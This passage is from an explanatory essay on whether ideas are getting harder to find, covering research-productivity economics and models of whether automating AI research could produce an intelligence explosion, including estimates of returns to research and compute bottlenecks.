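Somebody at the conference objected that if constant growth needs ever more researchers, science must stagnate when the supply of new researchers runs out. Alexander answered that straight trend lines have been more reliable than common-sense predictions that they will end, as anyone who doubted Moore's law in 1970 would have found. Bloom and colleagues' equation supports the objection. In the long run, growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. With a β of 3.4 and effort growing by only 1% a year, TFP would grow by about 0.3% a year. The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* also notes that growth has accelerated over the long run, because people's means of finding ideas have generally improved faster than ideas have got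 harder to find. Constant growth therefore describes the past century or two, but it is a doubtful default assumption for longer periods.

### Duplicated work and diluted talent

The case studies show that output does not scale with headcount. Depletion would produce that result, but so would researchers who duplicate each other's work. Economists represent duplication with λ, the power to which they raise the number of researchers:

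growth rate = constant × (effective researchers)^λ / A^β.

Suppose there is no depletion, so β is zero, and λ is 0.5. Eighteen times as many researchers would then produce √18, or about 4.2, times the growth, and chip density would have been growing by almost 150% a year by 2014. It was still growing by 35%, so something besides duplication must have reduced growth by another factor of 4.2. Duplication alone could explain a flat growth rate only if λ were zero, meaning the added researchers contributed nothing.

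However, duplication changes the estimate of β. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 when they estimated β at 0.2 and 3.4. If λ is 0.5, the same data give 0.1 and 1.7. Data on growth rates and research effort can identify only the ratio of β to λ, so some of what looks like depletion may be crowding.

The other main possible explanation is that the average researcher now has less ability for research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, model workers who choose between research and other jobs. The people best suited to research tend to choose it first, so the sector takes in people with less ability for research as it expands. Ekerdt and Wu estimate from earnings data that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially and that this accounts for a large part of the decline in research productivity. That part of the decline is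 temporary, since it stops when research stops taking a growing share of the workforce.

By Alexander's own figures, dilution can explain at most roughly a tenfold fall in research productivity out of the 25-fold one. The US population has grown about 2.5-fold since 1930, and the number of researchers about 25-fold. Even if every gifted person was already a researcher in 1930 and nobody else contributes anything, the number of useful researchers would have grown 2.5-fold with the population, and growth should have risen from 2% to 5%. It didn't, so dilution can't explain the remaining 2.5-fold fall. Its true share is probably smaller than tenfold, because many gifted people in 1930 had no chance of a university education.

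These data give less support to the complaint about academic life. Companies did the chip research that Bloom and colleagues count, so grant applications and long postdocs can't explain much of a decline there. Companies have their own bureaucracy, but attributing the decline to it would require evidence that it became many times worse.

Another problem is that research now relies heavily on inputs other than researchers' labour, such as equipment. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a 2024 working paper from the US Census Bureau, attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to these other inputs. Bloom and colleagues' spending measure includes them, while a plain count of scientists does not. But if equipment has become cheaper relative to wages, their measure understates how much more of it researchers now have, and output per unit of input has fallen further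 than they estimate.

### Are ideas getting harder to find, or growth?

The most direct challenge to the paper's conclusion is that the decline is real but caused by what happens after the discovery. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything that stops a good idea from spreading looks like a shortage of ideas. In Asterisk's example, if farmers didn't buy better seeds, yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

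Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked US patents to census records of American firms from 1977 onwards. They measured separately how much research spending went into each patent and how much growth followed. Their data reproduce the original puzzle, since research inputs tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, it gained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. The link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth did not weaken either. Instead, the growth that remained after accounting for patents fell, especially after 2002.

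Patents vary greatly in value, so Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. These also rose relative to research spending. Manufacturers' share of them fell from 73% to 12%, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services rose to 66%. The shift fits the mining model, in which researchers leave exhausted fields for new ones, and it means that studies of manufacturers alone miss much of the new output.

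Part of the disagreement again comes from the choice of units. Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar, an absolute amount, whereas Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth. If β lies between 0 and 1, each dollar buys more new ideas than it used to, but sustaining the same percentage growth still takes ever more dollars. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β of 3.4 for ideas but are compatible with one of 0.2. Fort and colleagues also object that Bloom's group lets β differ for every sector and period, so it can always fit the data and absorbs any other cause of slower growth, such as regulation.

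Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. The breakthrough measure is also limited because it tracks how much later inventors adopt a patent's language, which may not match how much the invention improves anything.

If ideas are as plentiful as ever, something else must be holding growth back. Asterisk blames markets, citing research that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that lagging firms now catch up with leaders more slowly. It also reports that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, and takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less. But patents would also lose value if inventions were getting smaller, so this evidence fits either explanation. Markets also can't explain the decline in chip research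 productivity, because transistor density doesn't depend on which firm sells the most.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer a third explanation. They find that the return on an extra dollar of research rose sharply in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They reconcile this with stagnant growth by arguing that rivals now make each innovation obsolete sooner, so firms have to innovate more just to keep their position. Research would then look unproductive in aggregate even while it paid off for individual firms.

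Both studies of firms begin in the late 1970s, but much of the decline happened earlier. Research effort rose about 20-fold from the 1930s but only about threefold in Fort and colleagues' data, which suggests that it rose six- or sevenfold before their data begin. Growth did not rise nearly as much in those decades, so research productivity fell. Weak competition or rapid obsolescence since the 1970s can't explain that earlier fall, but depletion, duplication and diluted talent all could.

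## What does it imply for research done by AI and for an intelligence explosion?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses the decline in research productivity to argue against an intelligence explosion. If each idea takes more research than the last, each improvement an AI system makes to itself will be harder than the one before, and the process should slow to a stop.

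*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from recent spending. Yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This is weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. The paper also assumes that in an explosion each improvement would take less effort than the one before, but the effort can keep rising as long as the supply of researchers rises faster.

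### When does the supply of researchers rise fast enough?

Let S be the number of AI researchers and A the quality of AI software. The equation for research with duplication and depletion is then

growth rate = constant × S^λ / A^β.

While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If software that is twice as good runs twice as many, S is proportional to A, and

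growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They add that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will run into physical limits.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an illustration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half and progress accelerates. If it takes six, they need three months and progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, because the second doubling takes more papers than the first.

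In the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. Here are two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | about 7% shorter | about 15% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 42 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |
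| Time for the whole series | about 15 years | no limit |

In the first case the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the equation predicts infinitely good software after about 15 years. The equation would stop being accurate before then. But even this "explosion" is slow, because growth takes more than 13 years to become ten times as fast as it was at the start.

So r determines whether progress accelerates, while its speed depends on the gap between λ and β and on the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took one month, the 15 years would shrink to 15 months. Software can also improve quickly when r is too low for progress to accelerate. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, and software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

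Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on an estimate for AI software, which the economic data do not provide. With λ at 1, Bloom's β of 0.2 for chips gives an r of about 5, so Moore's law would easily pass the test, while the β of 3.4 for the whole economy gives an r of 0.3. The comparison is generous, though, because Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment. As Chan and colleagues point out, r is lower if only the number of researchers grows.

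### Estimates for AI software

If software has improved at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of its efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency usually means how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard. The research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Forethought reports Epoch AI's central estimates of r as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

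Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, counted published papers instead and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. The estimate for language models was the highest, and the range of plausible values for each of the other two areas extended below 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the data poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which came from computer vision.

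They tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Effort grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year and efficiency at about 1.1, so r is 0.96. That figure assumes that efficiency roughly triples each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a newer estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, which would raise r to 2.0 and change the answer.

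These calculations assume that AI already does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the transition, when AI does only some of the research. In this model, AI progress increases the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) and the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

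| Source | What it covers | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, effort measured by papers | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI, effort measured by staff and compute | 0.96 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |
| Tadepalli | Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 (95%) |

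An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share ranged from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

Estimates of r have errors in both directions. Chan and colleagues note that compute grew rapidly over the same years, and that some software improvements help only at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical figures. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

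The speed of an explosion is even less certain than whether one would happen. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that extra researchers make each other more productive instead of duplicating work, and Tadepalli's model excludes values above 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, uses default values of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β. These give a similar r of 1.25, but the same tenfold speed-up would take more than six years.

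Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop sustains itself today. They calculate that for this to happen, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. By that estimate, AI is not yet accelerating its own progress without outside help, though its effect on research has been growing. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers, since no public data exist.

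### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

Most of these estimates treat research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that two-thirds of research spending at the leading companies goes to compute. In a standard economic model, adding researchers without adding chips would then bring only a third of the usual returns, and all their estimates of r would fall below 1.

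How serious the problem is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula

research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where γ is the weight on compute. If ρ is 1, labour can fully replace compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the one behind Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds cut. If ρ is negative, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research, however many AI researchers there are. Davidson used ρ in an earlier forecast of AI progress, and Alexander's 2023 summary on Astral Codex Ten, his current blog, is confusing on this point. It first describes 0 as meaning no bottlenecks, then later suggests that values near 0 mean bottlenecks dominate.

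Small differences in ρ have large effects. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold (exactly 32-fold with equal weights on labour and compute). With ρ at −0.5, the value in his earlier forecast, the speed-up would be only 4-fold.

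Even with a ceiling, software could improve very rapidly for a while. Suppose software was doubling every 12 months, the 32-fold speed-up arrives at once, and β is 0.5. Software would then double ten times in about 28 months, by which point depletion would have brought growth back to its original rate. That would be a thousandfold improvement without an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense.

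Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labor for compute, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so the companies' response should show how substitutable the two are. The answer depended on the model. When raw compute was the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and poses no barrier to an explosion. When the input was the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find.

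We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Ho and Whitfill propose a better test, which is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much they discover.

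Large training runs also limit how fast AI can improve. According to Chan and colleagues, they can take three months or more, so monthly doublings would have to come from shorter runs or from improving existing models.

### Alexander on AI researchers

Alexander's foraging model has no feedback loop, because the food his foragers collect doesn't increase their number. But he has long written about AI as a possible source of extra researchers. At the end of his 2018 post on Slate Star Codex, he cited a survey in which AI researchers expected AI to start doing science in about thirty years. If it does, research effort could keep growing, and progress could stay steady, even with a shortage of human researchers.

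In "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019), Alexander described an older loop, in which more people produced more ideas and those ideas supported more people. The loop broke down around 1960, when population growth slowed. In a 2025 podcast interview with Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that AI researchers would remove the population bottleneck and let the acceleration resume.

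His 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten relays a calculation by Davidson. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that by the time AI matches human researchers, a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. The chips that trained such an AI could then run 100 million copies of it, and he concludes that the first doubling would take about a month. But 4 million researcher-years divided among 100 million copies is 0.04 years, or about two weeks.

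The calculation allows for depletion but assumes no duplication. The copies would outnumber the original researchers 5,000 to 1, but if λ were 0.6, together they would work only about 166 times as fast, so a doubling that would take 20,000 people 200 years would take the copies 14 months. Alexander acknowledged that the result depends on whether so many researchers can usefully work in parallel.

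By June 2026 he was less sure of the outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he called the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He wrote that the process could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". He leaned towards later dates for advanced AI, partly because he couldn't fully follow the argument that compute won't slow the search for better algorithms.

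### Taller foragers or neglected ground?

The number of AI researchers may also matter less than their ability. In the interview with Patel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that running more AI researchers in parallel would bring steeply diminishing returns. He expected much of the gain to come from faster thinking and better judgment about which experiments to run.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn a similar idea into a model of AI research. A robot picks apples more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high branches. It quickly clears the low ones and then stalls until a taller robot arrives, and running a second copy doesn't help. They cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training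 time by about 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not yet groundbreaking. In the apple-picking model, progress sustains itself only if each generation of robots improves the next by more than the previous generation did.

AI research in mathematics had a large test in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts". Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) wrote in "New Math from OpenAI" that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted.

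Applying the foraging model to these results is this reference's inference, not Alexander's. A much taller forager should find fruit beside the camp, where everyone else has already searched. But an ordinary forager could also collect plenty by visiting thousands of spots where nobody had bothered to look. The mathematician Terence Tao described AI's earlier successes in roughly the second way, in remarks quoted by Cunningham and Shetty. He said AI was good at "systematically exploring this long tail and knocking off the easiest of the problems". At that point AI had helped solve about fifty of one set of problems, and about six hundred remained.

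Neglect can't explain everything OpenAI published that day. "The Mathocalypse" (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reported that one result was a method of multiplying whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Experts had widely believed that n log n was the best possible, so capable people had already worked on this problem. The result is good evidence that AI can reach higher fruit than human researchers can, but it doesn't show how many of the other results required that ability.

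One way to find out would be to give an older model a much larger budget for the same 372 problems, and to pay mathematicians to spend a few weeks each on a random sample. If they solved most of them, the main cause was neglect. Sorting all 4,000 problems by how much work people had already done on them would also help. A success rate that fell sharply as past effort increased would also suggest neglect.

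How far the results apply to AI research depends on why the model succeeded. Mathematics has thousands of open problems that hardly anyone is paid to work on, whereas AI companies have spent heavily on the search for better software. If the model succeeded mostly because the problems were neglected, it should find fewer easy improvements in AI research. If it succeeded because it was more able, it may find improvements that the companies' own researchers missed, and a more able successor could find more.
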